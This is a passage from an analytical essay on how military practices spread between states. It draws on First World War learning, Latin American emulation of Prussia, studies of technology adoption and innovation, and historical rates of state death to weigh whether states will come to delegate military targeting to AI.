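Other historians rate the French army much more highly. In *Introduction*, which opens a collection on how the war changed the armies, Philpott and Boff (2019) argue that the French had overtaken the Germans by late 1916, with a doctrine built on firepower and an increasingly scientific approach to planning. They note that the French attack on the first day of the Somme succeeded, while the British army, attacking alongside, had the worst day in its history. They also complain that Murray, in his chapter on the Western Front, ignores two decades of research and repeats an outdated story of incompetence.

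Philpott and Boff see a weakness in the uniformity that Hunzeker admires. They write that German staff officers were arrogant enough to think they always knew the right answer, and that when a method failed, they often tightened control instead of asking whether the method was wrong. This is hard to reconcile with Ludendorff publishing Lossberg's criticisms, unless the army became more rigid as the war turned against it, which is roughly what Philpott and Boff believe. If they are right, the strict central training that helps an army spread a good method may also make it slower to abandon a bad one.

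### What learning cost, and what it won

Finding a way out of the trenches took, in Hunzeker's words, "millions of lives". The three governments had strong reasons to hurry, since they were losing far more men than any of them had expected. Hunzeker argues that their generals looked for a solution almost from the start and did not simply repeat the same mistakes. But the problem was hard, and it kept changing because each side's defences improved along with the other's attacks. No army had thought beforehand about how it would learn, so each had to work that out during the war as well.

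Neither side could break the deadlock quickly, so an army that needed 18 months to change how it defended a trench had time to do so. The French army of 1940 did not, because Germany defeated it in six weeks. The record of the Western Front therefore shows what armies can learn in a long war between well-matched enemies, and is a poor guide to a war in which the first campaign decides the outcome. A government that plans to keep people in charge of targeting until it learns in a war that this is a mistake is relying on having a long war against a well-matched enemy.

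The German army, which Hunzeker and Lupfer regard as the fastest learner, lost the war. On the Somme in 1916, the British and French took 98 square miles in 140 days. On 21 March 1918, the Germans used their new assault tactics to take about 140 square miles in 24 hours, roughly 200 times the Allies' daily rate. But they could not turn this into a decisive breakthrough, because their guns and supplies failed to keep up with the infantry and French reinforcements arrived by lorry sooner than the Germans had expected. The Germans could train and equip only 56 of their 192 divisions for attack. They used these up in repeated offensives while American troops were joining the Allies, and by August the German army was exhausted.

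Murray argues that no army adapted its tactics better than Germany's in the two world wars, but Germany's strategy was so poor that it ended in catastrophe both times. Skill at one level of war did not make up for incompetence at another. Similarly, an army could be the first to delegate to AI, delegate well, and still lose to a country with more factories and more allies. That is a problem for the elimination argument, which requires the states with the better practice to win.

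Philpott and Boff would dispute that the better learners lost. In their view, by the last months of the war the Allies were responding to German innovations faster than Germany could respond to theirs, and Germany had fallen behind in innovation. Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Hunzeker looks at how quickly a new method reached the whole army, while Philpott and Boff look at how well each army responded to the other's latest move, so the Germans could have been ahead on one measure and behind on the other. It is also hard to tell how much of the Allies' improvement in 1918 came from learning and how much from having more men, tanks and guns. It is therefore safer to conclude that learning well did not guarantee victory than that it made no difference.

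### If the enemy soon has it too

The political scientist Matthew Tattar doubts that being first is worth much even on the battlefield. According to New Books Network's summary, *Innovation and adaptation in war* (Tattar, 2025) argues that enemies imitate or counter a successful method so quickly that its early advantage disappears before it can decide the war, so an army should put flexibility ahead of large innovations. The Signal gives the example of Ukraine and Russia, which both have drones and know how to counter them.

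Much of what happened on the Western Front fits this view. The Germans first used their elastic defence in a major battle in April 1917. By October the British had partly countered it with shallow attacks that stopped before reaching the main German reserves. The Germans responded by putting more men in the front line, suffered more casualties, and went back to holding it thinly. That winter the British adopted a version of the German system from captured documents. Philpott and Boff conclude that this constant exchange of innovation and countermeasure helped prolong the stalemate.

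If Tattar is right, an innovation is less likely to win a war, which further weakens the case for elimination. A state that delegates to AI would have to defeat its rivals in the short time before they caught up. But the practice is also more likely to spread. If the advantage disappears because the enemy has copied the method, both armies now use it without either having been destroyed. Learning can also spread a practice much faster than elimination. Elimination alone could take centuries, while on the Western Front all three armies had moved to more flexible assault tactics within about four years. They were rich industrial powers in close contact, so other armies might take longer.

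Armies sometimes copy a rival's methods badly. The British adopted the German layout of zones and strongpoints without properly understanding the role of counterattacks, and they did not adapt their training or chain of command to it. In March 1918 the Germans overran the British forward positions in the first rush. An army that copied a rival's autonomous weapons could make the same kind of mistake by buying the machines without adopting the testing, maintenance or supervision that made them work.

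An army under pressure can also learn to counter a rival's method instead of copying it. When British tanks appeared in September 1916, some German units asked for tanks of their own. Ludendorff thought lorries were a better use of scarce resources, so the army trained its gunners to fire directly at tanks, dug obstacles and rushed out a rifle that could pierce their armour. By the spring of 1918 it still had only a few German-built tanks and some captured ones. British tanks had put the Germans under real pressure, and the Germans had responded by learning how to stop them. A state whose rival delegates to AI might likewise work on jamming or deceiving the rival's machines and leave its own targeting decisions with people.

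## The view that states change in peacetime, by copying and planning

The armies of the Western Front had four years of war to learn from one another. Most armies spend most years at peace, and several scholars think states make most of their changes then, though they disagree about why. J. C. Sharman, who supplied the Darwinian and Lamarckian labels, thinks states copy whatever a respectable state has. Others find that states copy their rivals out of fear, while Stephen Rosen mainly credits senior officers who plan for a new kind of war.

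### Why states may be poor learners

Sharman accepts that organisations can learn from experience, but only under five conditions. He argues that states meet none of them:

1. Feedback must come often. Great powers rarely fight each other, so a government may see one result in a generation.
2. The environment must change slowly. By the next great war, the weapons and the alliances are different.
3. Causes must be simple. Allies, money, geography and luck all affect who wins, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of how an army fights.
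4. The learner must have a strong incentive. States that fail to learn usually survive anyway.
5. Reform must be easy. The people who would have to change an army often owe their positions to the way it already works.

Sharman argues against learning between great-power wars, and the case is strong. Europe's great powers did not fight one another for almost forty years after Waterloo, so an officer could spend his whole career without seeing the kind of war he was preparing for. Conditions look different during a long war.

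Feedback is the clearest difference between war and peacetime, since an army in a battle like the Somme has new results to study almost every day. Incentives are also stronger in war, because failure kills soldiers every week and can get a general dismissed, as Falkenhayn was in 1916.

If anything, conditions change faster in a long war than in peacetime, because the enemy is looking for an answer to every new method, as the British were with the German elastic defence. But learning depends on how many results an army sees before conditions change, and even a few months of daily fighting provide plenty.

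Causes are still hard to identify, but an army at war can ask narrower questions than a government wondering why France lost in 1870. It can compare divisions that held the front line thinly with divisions that crowded it, and see which lost fewer men. A long war probably helps least with reform. It discredits some defenders of the old methods but leaves little time to retrain.

Sharman's objection therefore only slightly weakens the argument for wartime learning when the war is long. It is a bigger problem for the view that governments at peace can work out what they should adopt by studying other people's wars.

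### Spiked helmets

If states cannot tell what works, they need another way to decide what to copy. Sharman, drawing on sociology, argues that they go by legitimacy. Governments copy the institutions that other governments regard as modern and proper, even without evidence that they are effective, because having them wins acceptance abroad and at home.

His example is the Prussian helmets of Latin American armies. King Friedrich Wilhelm of Prussia designed the *Pickelhaube*, a spiked helmet, in 1842. *Featured Object* (Jennings 2004), a museum note on the helmet, lists Chile, Colombia, Venezuela and Ecuador among the countries whose soldiers or police have worn it with ceremonial uniforms. The spike seems to have had no use for these armies beyond making them look Prussian.

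Yet, as Jennings points out, the helmet had prestige because German soldiers had won battles in it. Success in war made the Prussian army look both effective and respectable, so we can't tell from the helmet alone whether the South Americans wanted effectiveness or respectability. Looking at what else they copied, and when, helps answer that.

Under the legitimacy argument, states may adopt the visible signs of delegating to AI while delegating little. A government could found an AI command and fly a drone swarm over a parade while its officers still chose every target. The desire for legitimacy could also spread restraint. If the most respected armed forces kept people in charge of targeting and publicized it, others might copy them.

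### What the South Americans were afraid of

*Military Emulation in Chile, 1885–1914*, a chapter of Resende-Santos's (2007) book on the mass army, describes a "root and branch" remaking of the Chilean army on the Prussian model, covering its weapons, conscription, officer training and general staff. The political scientist Raúl Madrid gives the details in *Military Professionalization and the Decline of Revolts in South America*. A German mission under Captain Emil Körner arrived in 1885. Chile opened selective academies for junior and non-commissioned officers in 1887, sent 130 officers to train in Germany between 1895 and 1913, and introduced universal conscription in 1900. Copying only the uniforms would have been far cheaper, which suggests that the government wanted more than to look modern.

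The order in which other countries followed also suggests that fear was a motive. Argentina, Chile's rival across the Andes, hired military advisers in the 1880s and a German mission in 1899, and introduced conscription a year after Chile did. Peru and Bolivia still claimed land that Chile had taken from them. Peru hired a French mission in 1895, and Bolivia hired a French one in 1905 and a German one in 1910. Colombia, Ecuador and Venezuela, which had less to fear from Chile, later hired Chileans to teach them the Prussian system. All three are on Jennings's list of helmet-wearers, so legitimacy may explain the later adopters better than the early ones.

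Neither elimination nor wartime learning fits this case well. Chile had won its last war, the War of the Pacific of 1879–83, so it had no defeat to learn from, though victory had left it with resentful neighbours. It took its model from a war on another continent, Prussia's defeat of France in 1870–71, which a review quoted in Far Outliers' *Prussianizing Latin American Armies* (2009) identifies as the source of the urge to copy. Sharman would object that a single war with many causes is thin evidence for choosing which army to copy. Peru, after all, chose the French army, which had lost that war but had since been rebuilt partly along Prussian lines.

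South America had no major war between states from 1884 to 1929, though Madrid cites a count of 31 disputes between 1884 and 1918 in which a state used, threatened or displayed force. He adds that these countries probably risked losing territory and lives, but not annihilation. That risk was enough to set off copying across the continent. A state could similarly delegate to AI because it feared losing a province, even if no one believed its independence was at stake.

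Some threatened states were slow to reform. In *Military Emulation in Argentina, 1895–1930*, Resende-Santos reports that Argentina relied on its old army for about a decade after Chile began reforming its own, and that lack of money was not the reason, since Argentina was among the richest countries in the world. By 1896 its war minister was warning that the country could no longer improvise armies. Money mattered elsewhere. Madrid argues that the threat of war made stronger armies necessary and an export boom made them affordable. Bolivia, Ecuador and Paraguay professionalised later than the others.

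The new armies were better at putting down rebellions. Madrid counts revolts involving at least 500 rebels and finds an average of 45 active per decade between 1830 and 1899, but 21 per decade in the next thirty years. Most of the fall came in revolts led from outside the state. Military coups continued at much the same rate, and a more confident officer corps may have encouraged some of them. The reforms therefore changed what the armies could do, which counts against the idea that the copying was mostly for show. But there was no major war between the states that copied, so we don't know whether they had copied what they would have needed to defeat a neighbour.

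### Two centuries of railways, telephones and tractors

Milner and Solstad ask whether fear of other states speeds up the adoption of technology in general. They start with a simple model in which a government decides how far to support a new technology. Established firms reward the government for blocking it, consumers want it, and everyone wants the country to do well in disputes with foreign states.

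In the model, two states in a dispute fight only if they are fairly evenly matched. Otherwise the weaker one backs down, so extra strength is most valuable when many of a country's possible opponents are about as strong as it is. If *p* is the chance of a dispute and rivals' strengths are spread evenly between –*γ* and *γ*, the benefit of a little more strength is proportional to *p*/*γ*. Halving the spread doubles the benefit, which makes the government more willing to disappoint the firms.

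To test this, Milner and Solstad needed a measure of how unevenly states share power. They used an existing index:

C = √[(Σπᵢ² – 1/n) / (1 – 1/n)]

Here *n* is the number of states and *πᵢ* is state *i*'s share of the world's power resources, averaged over population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, and energy use. C is 0 if all states are equal and 1 if one state has all the resources. In a world of five states with 40, 30, 10, 10 and 10% of the resources, C is about 0.32. If the strongest state loses ten points to one of the weakest, C falls to about 0.22. The actual value of C ranged from 0.22 to 0.42 over the period they studied.

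They compared this with the spread of twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. For each technology in each country, they calculated the yearly growth in units per person, such as kilometres of railway per person. They stopped counting a technology once its use began to fall in the country that used it most, so that a country would not appear less advanced because it had replaced telegrams with telephones.

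Adoption was faster when power was less concentrated. On average, the number of units per head grew by 4.26% a year. When C was one standard deviation lower, at 0.24 instead of 0.28, the expected rate was 5.6%, about 31% higher. This effect was larger than that of a similar shift in how democratic a country was, or of a recent civil war. It grew by about a fifth when Milner and Solstad excluded televisions and cash machines, which have little use in defence. They also found that changes in concentration helped predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse.

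In their data, a country that had been in an interstate war the year before adopted technology about 0.4 percentage points faster, a difference barely distinguishable from zero. For civilian technology at least, the general level of rivalry mattered more than whether a country had just been fighting. This favours anticipation over wartime learning, although war also destroys railways and telephone lines, which could hide some of its effect on adoption.

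The statistical evidence is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests. The main test uses more than 82,000 observations, but every country has the same value of C in a given year, so the result depends on fewer than 200 values of C. Concentration also changes slowly, and many other things changed slowly over the same two centuries. Milner and Solstad got a similar answer from a test with one observation per year, and they tried many other checks. They acknowledge that cause and effect will always be hard to separate here, partly because technology makes states powerful.

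The case study of Sweden's railways shows the mechanism more directly. By 1853 the Swedish parliament had spent more than 25 years rejecting proposals to fund railways, and private attempts had failed. The Crimean War broke out that October, more than a thousand miles away. Parliament met in November and soon agreed to large public investment. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. The Swedes had learned nothing new about the technology, since they had long known that railways could move troops, but defence now seemed more urgent. By the early 1870s Sweden was spending nearly 15% of government revenue on building railways.

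This is a good example of anticipation, but it fits the theory about concentration poorly. The index had fallen by only a third of a standard deviation between 1845 and 1853. Milner and Solstad's own estimate implies that a fall of this size should raise adoption by less than half a percentage point a year, so the fall seems unlikely to have influenced parliament as much as the outbreak of a war did.

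Milner and Solstad counted machines, and note that they left out changes such as new management practices, which delegation more closely resembles. A country can own thousands of drones that could choose their own targets and still require an officer to choose, yet it would look like an eager adopter in data of this kind. Milner and Solstad's theory does offer some hope to anyone who favours restraint, because when a few states hold most of the power, they may find it easier to cooperate in holding a technology back. The United States and the Soviet Union did this when they worked to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

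### Officers who make careers out of an idea

Fear gives a government a reason to change, but someone in the armed forces still has to work out what to change and persuade colleagues to accept it. Rosen (1994), in *Winning the Next War*, argues that senior officers usually do this work, that they do it in peacetime, and that war makes it harder.

Rosen uses the word innovation only for large changes, in which a main branch of the armed forces starts to fight in a new way or a new branch appears. He calls doing an accepted job better reform. According to *Winning the Next War*, a peacetime innovation starts when respected senior officers notice a broad shift in their country's position. They develop a theory of how to win under the new conditions and work out what tasks it requires. Then they make sure that officers who specialise in those tasks can reach high rank. Otherwise, ambitious officers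 avoid that work and the idea is abandoned when its sponsors retire.

American aircraft carriers are one of Rosen's main examples. The US Navy had poor intelligence about Japan's fleet in the 1920s, so it could not simply react to what the Japanese were building. But it knew that the United States had commitments across the Pacific and aircraft were improving, and it used war games to explore what carriers might do before it had many of them. Admiral William Moffett and others gave naval aviators a route to senior command. In contrast, when President Kennedy pressed the US Army to take counterinsurgency seriously in the early 1960s, the army never made it a good career, and officers complied formally but changed little in practice.

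By this standard, a defence minister's order to adopt AI achieves little. A better sign of change is whether officers who command autonomous units get promoted over those who command ships, squadrons and tanks. Building a new generation of commanders takes many years, so delegation that depends on it would spread slowly even if the software were ready.

Rosen accepts that armed forces innovate during wars, but he thinks they usually do it too late to affect the result, because they first have to discover what to measure. The British army could not judge the tank's value until it began to measure success by the manpower that tanks saved. American submarine crews learned to hunt Japanese merchant ships fairly quickly, largely because the navy replaced cautious captains with younger ones, but the navy was slow to see how badly the sinkings were hurting Japan's economy. Even the expert analysts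 working on the bombing campaign against Germany misjudged the importance of ball-bearing factories and were slow to recognize the importance of oil.

These cases show a limit to what militaries can learn from a long war. A crew learns each day whether it sank a ship, but an admiral can't tell from those results whether sinking ships is winning the war. Similarly, an army that delegates targeting to AI could collect excellent data on how many vehicles its drones hit each day and remain just as unsure whether hitting them mattered.

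Rosen draws mostly on American experience in the twentieth century. Two oceans separated the United States from its main enemies, so it had time in the 1920s and 1930s to think about aircraft carriers. Countries with an enemy on the border have less opportunity to innovate in peacetime.

### Whether Ukraine broke the pattern

The most direct reply to Rosen comes from one such country, Ukraine. In August 2026 Mykyta Zhuiko, a colonel with twenty years in the Ukrainian armed forces, published *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* in Small Wars Journal. He argues that Ukraine has done in wartime what Rosen thought took decades of peace. Its soldiers began by using commercial drones to make up for Russia's larger numbers. In February 2024, two years after the full-scale invasion, Ukraine made its Unmanned Systems Forces a separate branch, which meets Rosen's definition of innovation.

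Zhuiko gives several reasons for the speed. Civilian firms now develop much of the relevant technology, so an army can buy it ready-made. Digital networks carry results from the front almost at once. Small units and volunteers tried out ideas, and the successful ideas attracted money and official support, so senior leaders mainly had to combine and spread them. The threat to the country's survival also reduced bureaucratic delays. Zhuiko concludes that Rosen's model is right about slower, industrial-era armed forces but incomplete for modern war.

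Ukraine refutes any strict rule that armed forces cannot innovate during a war, but Rosen's claim is weaker than that. In one of his own cases, the British army first sent tanks into battle in September 1916, 25 months after it entered the First World War, and created a separate Tank Corps in July 1917, just under three years in. Ukraine took two years to create its new branch. That faster timing alone hardly shows that the old limits "no longer apply", as Zhuiko puts it. Rosen would also want to know whether the new branch changed the course of the war, and whether its officers will still be being promoted ten years after the fighting stops.

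The starting point is also debatable, since the conflict began in 2014, as Zhuiko notes, and Ukraine had eight years of lower-level fighting in which to prepare. He picked Ukraine because it innovated, but a fair test would include armies that faced a similar threat and did not innovate. Nor is he a neutral judge of the armed forces' record, because his last post was in their strategic communication directorate.

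Russia is the second case. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (2026), an article from the US Army War College, describes continuous improvements to Russian drones under wartime shortages, which it calls "innovation driven by constraint". The improvements include longer range, bigger warheads and software that can detect and track targets automatically. Rosen would call most of this reform, since the drones do the same job better, although letting software find the target could become a larger change. Two armies in one war are a small sample, and they are not independent cases because they learned from each other. The safest reading is that cheap commercial technology has shortened the time armed forces need to innovate in a long war, but it gives little help to a country that has only weeks.

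### When the peacetime bet is wrong

Rosen looked for peacetime innovations in the US armed forces that had clearly been mistakes, and reported finding none. Kuo (2022), a political scientist who has taught at the US Naval War College, thinks this is typical of a field that studies successes and then assumes that innovation makes armies stronger. Kuo argues that innovation can make armies weaker, because they often run down an old capability to build a new one.

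In Kuo's theory, the danger is greatest when an army's commitments are growing while its money and manpower are shrinking, which he calls a "wicked mismatch". Officers fear that they cannot do what the government expects of them, so they become receptive to radical proposals that promise more for less. They read trial results generously, dismiss critics and rush. When war comes, the new capability falls short of their hopes, and the old one that might have compensated for it has deteriorated. The army then has to relearn its former methods while fighting. If an army faces only one of the two pressures, Kuo expects it to move more gradually and test more.

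Kuo's main case is British tanks. Following more recent historians, Kuo says the British were in some ways more radical than the Germans, contrary to the familiar story in which conservative British generals ignored the tank while the Germans invented a revolutionary new kind of warfare. Between the wars, the British built armoured brigades consisting almost entirely of tanks and expected them to fight with very little help from infantry or artillery. The Germans added engines and radios to the combined-arms methods they had developed by 1918, and most of their army still moved on foot, by horse or by rail. British armoured forces performed poorly against the Germans in the North African desert in 1941–42.

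The German success therefore owed a good deal to wartime learning that the army had kept up in peacetime. The comparison is a limited test, since Kuo says that only the British case tests the theory directly and that he makes no prediction about whether armies under milder pressure will innovate well. One army's bad experience with tanks shows that harmful innovation happens, but it can't show how often it happens.

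This view suggests that the most likely mistake in delegating to AI early is to get rid of the people the software replaces. An army that lets machines choose targets may stop training the analysts and officers who used to choose them, and could need years to replace them. If an enemy then found a way to deceive the machines, the army would have neither working software nor anyone practised in doing the job by hand. The risk would be highest for countries that are short of recruits and money and see AI as a way to manage with fewer people.

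Peacetime enthusiasm makes this mistake more likely. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* finds that American planners tend to overestimate a new technology's short-term effects and underestimate its long-term ones. Competition between the services contributes to this, as do programme managers who exaggerate to win funding. The US Department of War's AI strategy of January 2026 shows some of the haste that Kuo describes, though haste alone is not enough for a wicked mismatch.

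The Carnegie Endowment (2026) worries more about delay. It finds that technical limits, institutional inertia and the difficulty of fitting new systems into existing forces hold back American military AI, and warns that the next war may not allow time to adjust. It wants the Pentagon's workforce to accept more industrial and operational risk. This conflicts less with Kuo's view than it seems to, because an army can take risks in building new systems without taking the same risks in giving up existing capabilities. Rosen similarly advised developing several prototypes when technology is uncertain and delaying bulk purchases until more is known. For AI, that would mean testing machines that can choose targets while continuing to train and promote the officers who choose them now. Doing both costs more than doing either, so armies that want AI mainly to save money or manpower will find it hardest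 to keep people as a fallback.

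## How often lagging states have actually been destroyed

The elimination argument depends on how many states lost their independence to another state, and on whether militarily weak states lost it more often than strong ones. The main studies compare states by size or power and do not record which had fallen behind their rivals in military methods, so they test the argument only indirectly. A state's size does not determine how modern its army is.

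### Small European states that outlived large ones

Tilly gave more than one estimate of how far Europe consolidated. His early essay gives 500 political units in 1500. His later work gives 200 in 1500 and as few as 25 in 1918, as Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues (2023) report in *War Did Make States*. A fall from 200 states to 25 over 418 years is a net loss of 0.5% a year, or about 0.7% if the starting number is 500. These estimates are rough, and they don't separate states that armies destroyed from states that ended because a ruler married or inherited.

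For *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2016), the political scientist Scott Abramson used maps instead of estimates, tracing the borders of European states from 1100 to 1790. He counted a political unit as a state if no foreign power occupied it, it could raise taxes, and it did not share its ruler with another unit. Hundreds of German and Italian principalities, bishoprics and free cities met these criteria at some point. In his data, the number of states fell from 263 in 1490 to 215 in 1790, a net loss of less than 0.1% a year.

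The average state grew from about 33,000 square kilometres in 1400 to 71,000 in 1790, but a few very large states pulled the average up. The median state shrank from about 15,100 square kilometres in 1100 to about 290 in 1790, less than twice the size of Liechtenstein.

Abramson then examined which states died, using a Cox model to estimate how much a characteristic such as size raised or lowered the risk of death among states that still existed. Larger states were at greater risk. Among states that had already lasted a century, one at the 75th percentile of size was about a third less likely to survive the next period than one at the 25th. Tilly's theory predicts the opposite. It also predicts that small states fared worse once cannon, fortresses and standing armies made war more expensive, but Abramson found no sign of such a change in any period.

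His explanation is that small states were often rich, and before mass conscription money could buy an army. In the fifteenth century Venice had 60% more revenue than France. A wealthy town could hire an Italian mercenary captain and his men for a season. Towns could also pool their forces. In 1385 the Swabian League of German towns raised more than 13,000 soldiers, but three years later it lost a battle to a smaller force, partly because some forty commissioners had to agree on every manoeuvre.

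Small states therefore survived in large numbers, but many of them were not weak. A small town that could hire the same gunners and pikemen as a king was not lagging militarily. Abramson's results are strong evidence against the idea that war eliminated small states, but much weaker evidence on whether it eliminated states that fought badly.

### What wars did to the map

Cederman and colleagues took Abramson's borders for 1490 to 1790 and matched them to a catalogue of 346 wars between states. Whenever territory changed hands, they checked whether the state that gained it and the state that lost it had just been fighting each other. They also measured how concentrated the map was:

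Concentration = Σsᵢ²

Here *sᵢ* is state *i*'s share of Europe's total area, so the result is the chance that two places picked at random belong to the same state. It rose from 0.09 in 1490 to 0.23 in 1790, which is roughly equivalent to going from eleven equally large states to four or five.

War accounts for much of the change in territory. Prussia and Russia grew mainly by fighting. The Habsburgs gained land early on through their famous marriages, but later took huge areas from the Ottomans by force. France, however, gained slightly more land peacefully than through war. Across more than three million observations of pairs of states, large states took far more land from small ones in wartime than in peacetime, and states that had conquered before tended to conquer again.

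Cederman and colleagues at first found, as Abramson had, that large states died more often and that being at war made little difference overall to the risk of death. Their results changed when they let the effect of size differ between war and peace. Coefficients in the supplement to *War Did Make States*, from a version of the model that also allows for the growth of towns, imply that a state ten times as large as another had about an 80% higher risk of dying in peacetime, but about a 35% lower risk in wartime. Being at war multiplied the risk nearly tenfold for a state of the median size in 1790, but made no difference for a state of about 48,000 square kilometres, a little larger than Switzerland.

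This is the best statistical support for elimination in early modern Europe, but it is fragile. When Cederman and colleagues add each state's earlier gains and losses to the model, larger states are again at greater risk, even in war. In this version, a record of winning territory by force protects a state instead. They suggest that such states had become "battle hardened". That fits the elimination argument rather better than size does, because a record of conquest is a more direct sign of fighting well, though it may also reflect good allies or good luck.

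### Why the two studies disagree

Since both studies use the same borders, they differ mainly in what they measure. Abramson gives every state equal weight, while Cederman and colleagues' measure of concentration gives more weight to large ones. When Prussia took Silesia from the Habsburgs, its share of the map grew, but no state was destroyed. So territory in Europe could become much more concentrated while most small states survived.

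The Holy Roman Empire makes the difference especially large. Abramson's data show 206 states in central Europe in 1600, while another historical atlas, which treats most of the Empire as a single unit, shows 25. Cederman and colleagues think Abramson's treatment is more accurate because the Empire's princes taxed their own subjects and fought one another. But they point out that it adds many tiny states to the data, which makes Tilly's theory harder to confirm. Their main results mostly hold with the other atlas too.

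Abramson also did not separate deaths in war from deaths in peace. A kingdom whose ruling family died out could pass peacefully to a foreign cousin, and his model counts that as a death, just like a conquest. His data begin in 1100, almost four centuries before the period when, according to Tilly, war began to favour large states.

Both studies suggest that elimination played a limited role. Cederman and colleagues conclude that war drove the growth of the great powers, but they find little support for a "drastic 'Darwinian' process" that worked only by conquest and absorption. Much of the territory the great powers won consisted of provinces taken from states that survived.

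Even Russia, one of the winners, expanded partly because it learned from war. Peter the Great rebuilt the Russian army on Western lines after fighting the Swedes, and the new army later helped Russia conquer Livonia and eastern Finland. Sweden lost much of what it had conquered in the previous century, and Spain also gained and then lost territory in Europe. The leading states of one century did not always survive as great powers in the next, so selection did not keep favouring the same states.

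### A faster death rate, from all causes

The net fall in the number of states understates how many died, because new states also formed. *The entrepreneurial state* (Works in Progress, 2023) describes research by David Schönholzer and Eric Weese that comes closer to a gross rate. They followed more than 2,000 cities from 1000 to 1850 and found that the average state with at least one city lasted less than a century. If the risk was fairly constant, more than 1% of such states died each year.

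That figure includes states that ended through revolution or inheritance, as well as short-lived rebel governments. The Anabaptist republic in Münster lasted just over a year, and the United Belgian States lasted from January to December 1790. Established states must have fallen to foreign armies at a lower rate.

Schönholzer and Weese do find some evidence that better states replaced worse ones. When a city changed rulers, its population temporarily fell by almost 30% relative to cities that had not changed hands. After allowing for this loss, they estimate a lasting gain of 20%, partly because states that governed cities well took over more of them. However, they judge states by how cities grew, and a government can be good for trade but poor at war. The essay also stresses that European states copied one another's successful innovations without annexation. Parliaments spread this way from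 Castile to much of western Europe.

Deaths also came in bursts. Napoleon's armies eliminated many of the small German states. This is probably the best European case for elimination by a particular military practice, since revolutionary France had the mass army and its victims did not. The change lasted, and in the other atlas Europe's concentration stayed above 0.3 for the rest of the nineteenth century. But a bishopric with a few thousand subjects died because it was tiny. It could not have raised a useful mass army even with conscription, so copying France would not have saved it.

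Concentration briefly reached a higher peak of about 0.37 during the Second World War. It then fell to 0.26 during the Cold War and 0.17 after the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up. By this measure, Europe is now about as fragmented as it was in the early seventeenth century.

### State deaths since 1816

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal made the first systematic study of state death in the modern period. She defines it as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state, which can happen through annexation or occupation. Using her data, Sharman counts 50 of 206 states (about 24%) as conquered by other states since 1816, but only 15 of those as permanently gone.

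Fazal (2022) writes in *The Return of Conquest?* that about half of the states that died violently later came back, which is a lower rate than the 35 out of 50 that Sharman's count implies. The figures may differ because of how closely a restored state has to resemble the old one to be counted. Elimination works only if conquests last, and on either count a large share of them did not.

Between 1816 and 1945, when there were about 65 states, about a third as many as now, a state disappeared every three years on average. That is an annual death rate of 0.5%. If only three in ten deaths were permanent, as Sharman's count suggests, the annual rate of permanent deaths was about 0.15%.

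Location strongly affected which states died. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, argues that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, are especially vulnerable because each rival fears the other will take the buffer first. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided Poland between 1772 and 1795, and Japan annexed Korea after wars with China and Russia. Valeriano and Van Benthuysen (2012), in *When States Die*, add that states in territorial disputes are also more likely to die.

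Fazal found little connection between how powerful a state was and whether it survived. If elimination were the main process, weak states should have died noticeably more often than strong ones. One can still defend a weaker version of the argument, in which a dangerous location leads to attack and a bad army makes the attack fatal. Prussia, like Poland, lay among powerful rivals, and Swedish troops had occupied its core during the Thirty Years' War. But Prussia built an effective army and helped to divide Poland, which was much larger. Still, two cases cannot outweigh the general pattern Fazal found.

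Conquest of whole states has become rare since 1945. Fazal's 2022 article mentions four recognised states that lost their independence by force between 1945 and 2021: South Vietnam, Kuwait, Afghanistan and Iraq. Assuming an average of 150 states over those 76 years, that is about 0.04% of states a year. Adding Hungary in 1956 and Cambodia in 1978, where invaders installed friendly governments, raises the rate only to 0.05%. Of these six states, only South Vietnam never returned as a state.

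### The polities that the lists leave out

Lists of states after 1816 mostly contain governments that European powers recognised. They omit many African and Asian polities that Europeans conquered, which could hide the cases in which laggards were destroyed. The sociologist David Strang counted 263 unrecognised polities that became colonies or protectorates, more than five times the 50 recognised states that fell to conquest.

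If all 263 unrecognised polities existed in 1816 and fell at a steady pace until 1945, there would have been a little over 300 deaths in 130 years, including those of recognised states, among an average of about 195 polities. The annual death rate would be 1.2%, more than double the rate for recognised states alone. This is probably too high, since some of these polities fell earlier and the calculation leaves out unrecognised polities that survived. Still, the usual lists clearly understate how often political communities were destroyed.

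Many of the victims faced armies with far better weapons but also lacked recognition, so their destruction is not clear evidence of the kind of elimination that writers on AI have in mind. In *Anomaly and commonplace in European political expansion* (1991), Strang finds that recognised polities were much less likely to become colonies, and argues that the balance of power does not easily explain this. Fazal likewise finds that countries hosting European embassies and consulates were more likely to survive, whereas trade agreements gave little protection. Britain, for example, signed treaties with Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab but never opened diplomatic missions there, and later took all three.

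Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves*, finds that European states took no territory from one another's established colonies between 1815 and 1914, although they fought eighteen wars with one another inside Europe. Some of these colonies would have been easy to take. In 1914, for example, the two main ports of German East Africa had no coastal defences. Such colonies had been safe until then because European governments regarded a German colony as legitimate and an African kingdom as open to conquest.

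Military weakness made conquest possible in both cases, but Europeans conquered only when they thought the victim had no right to its territory. Elimination was therefore much more common than the standard lists show, and most of the victims were polities that were not recognized as states. Almost every state that might now delegate to AI, or decline to, has that recognition.

### How states compare with firms

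The elimination view was inspired by an economic argument about firms, and roughly one in ten American firms closes each year. The table applies each death rate to the earlier example of 20 delegating states among 200, again assuming that only lagging states are eliminated and that none of them starts delegating.

| Population | Deaths per year | Time to remove 178 of 180 laggards |
|---|---|---|
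| American firms | About 10% | About 43 years |
| Recognised and unrecognised polities, 1816–1945 (high estimate) | 1.2% | About 370 years |
| European states with a city, 1000–1850 (all causes) | Just over 1% | Under 450 years |
| Recognised states, 1816–1945 | 0.5% | About 900 years |
| Recognised states, 1816–1945 (permanent deaths only) | 0.15% | About 3,000 years |
| Recognised states, 1946–2021 | 0.04% | About 13,000 years |

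This comparison somewhat overstates how much more often competition destroys firms than states. Many firms that close are small businesses whose owners retire or find other work, and a country is more like a large company, which tends to last longer. But even if only one closure in five had anything to do with competition, firms would still die from it at four times the rate at which recognised states died before 1945, and about fifty times the rate at which states have died since.

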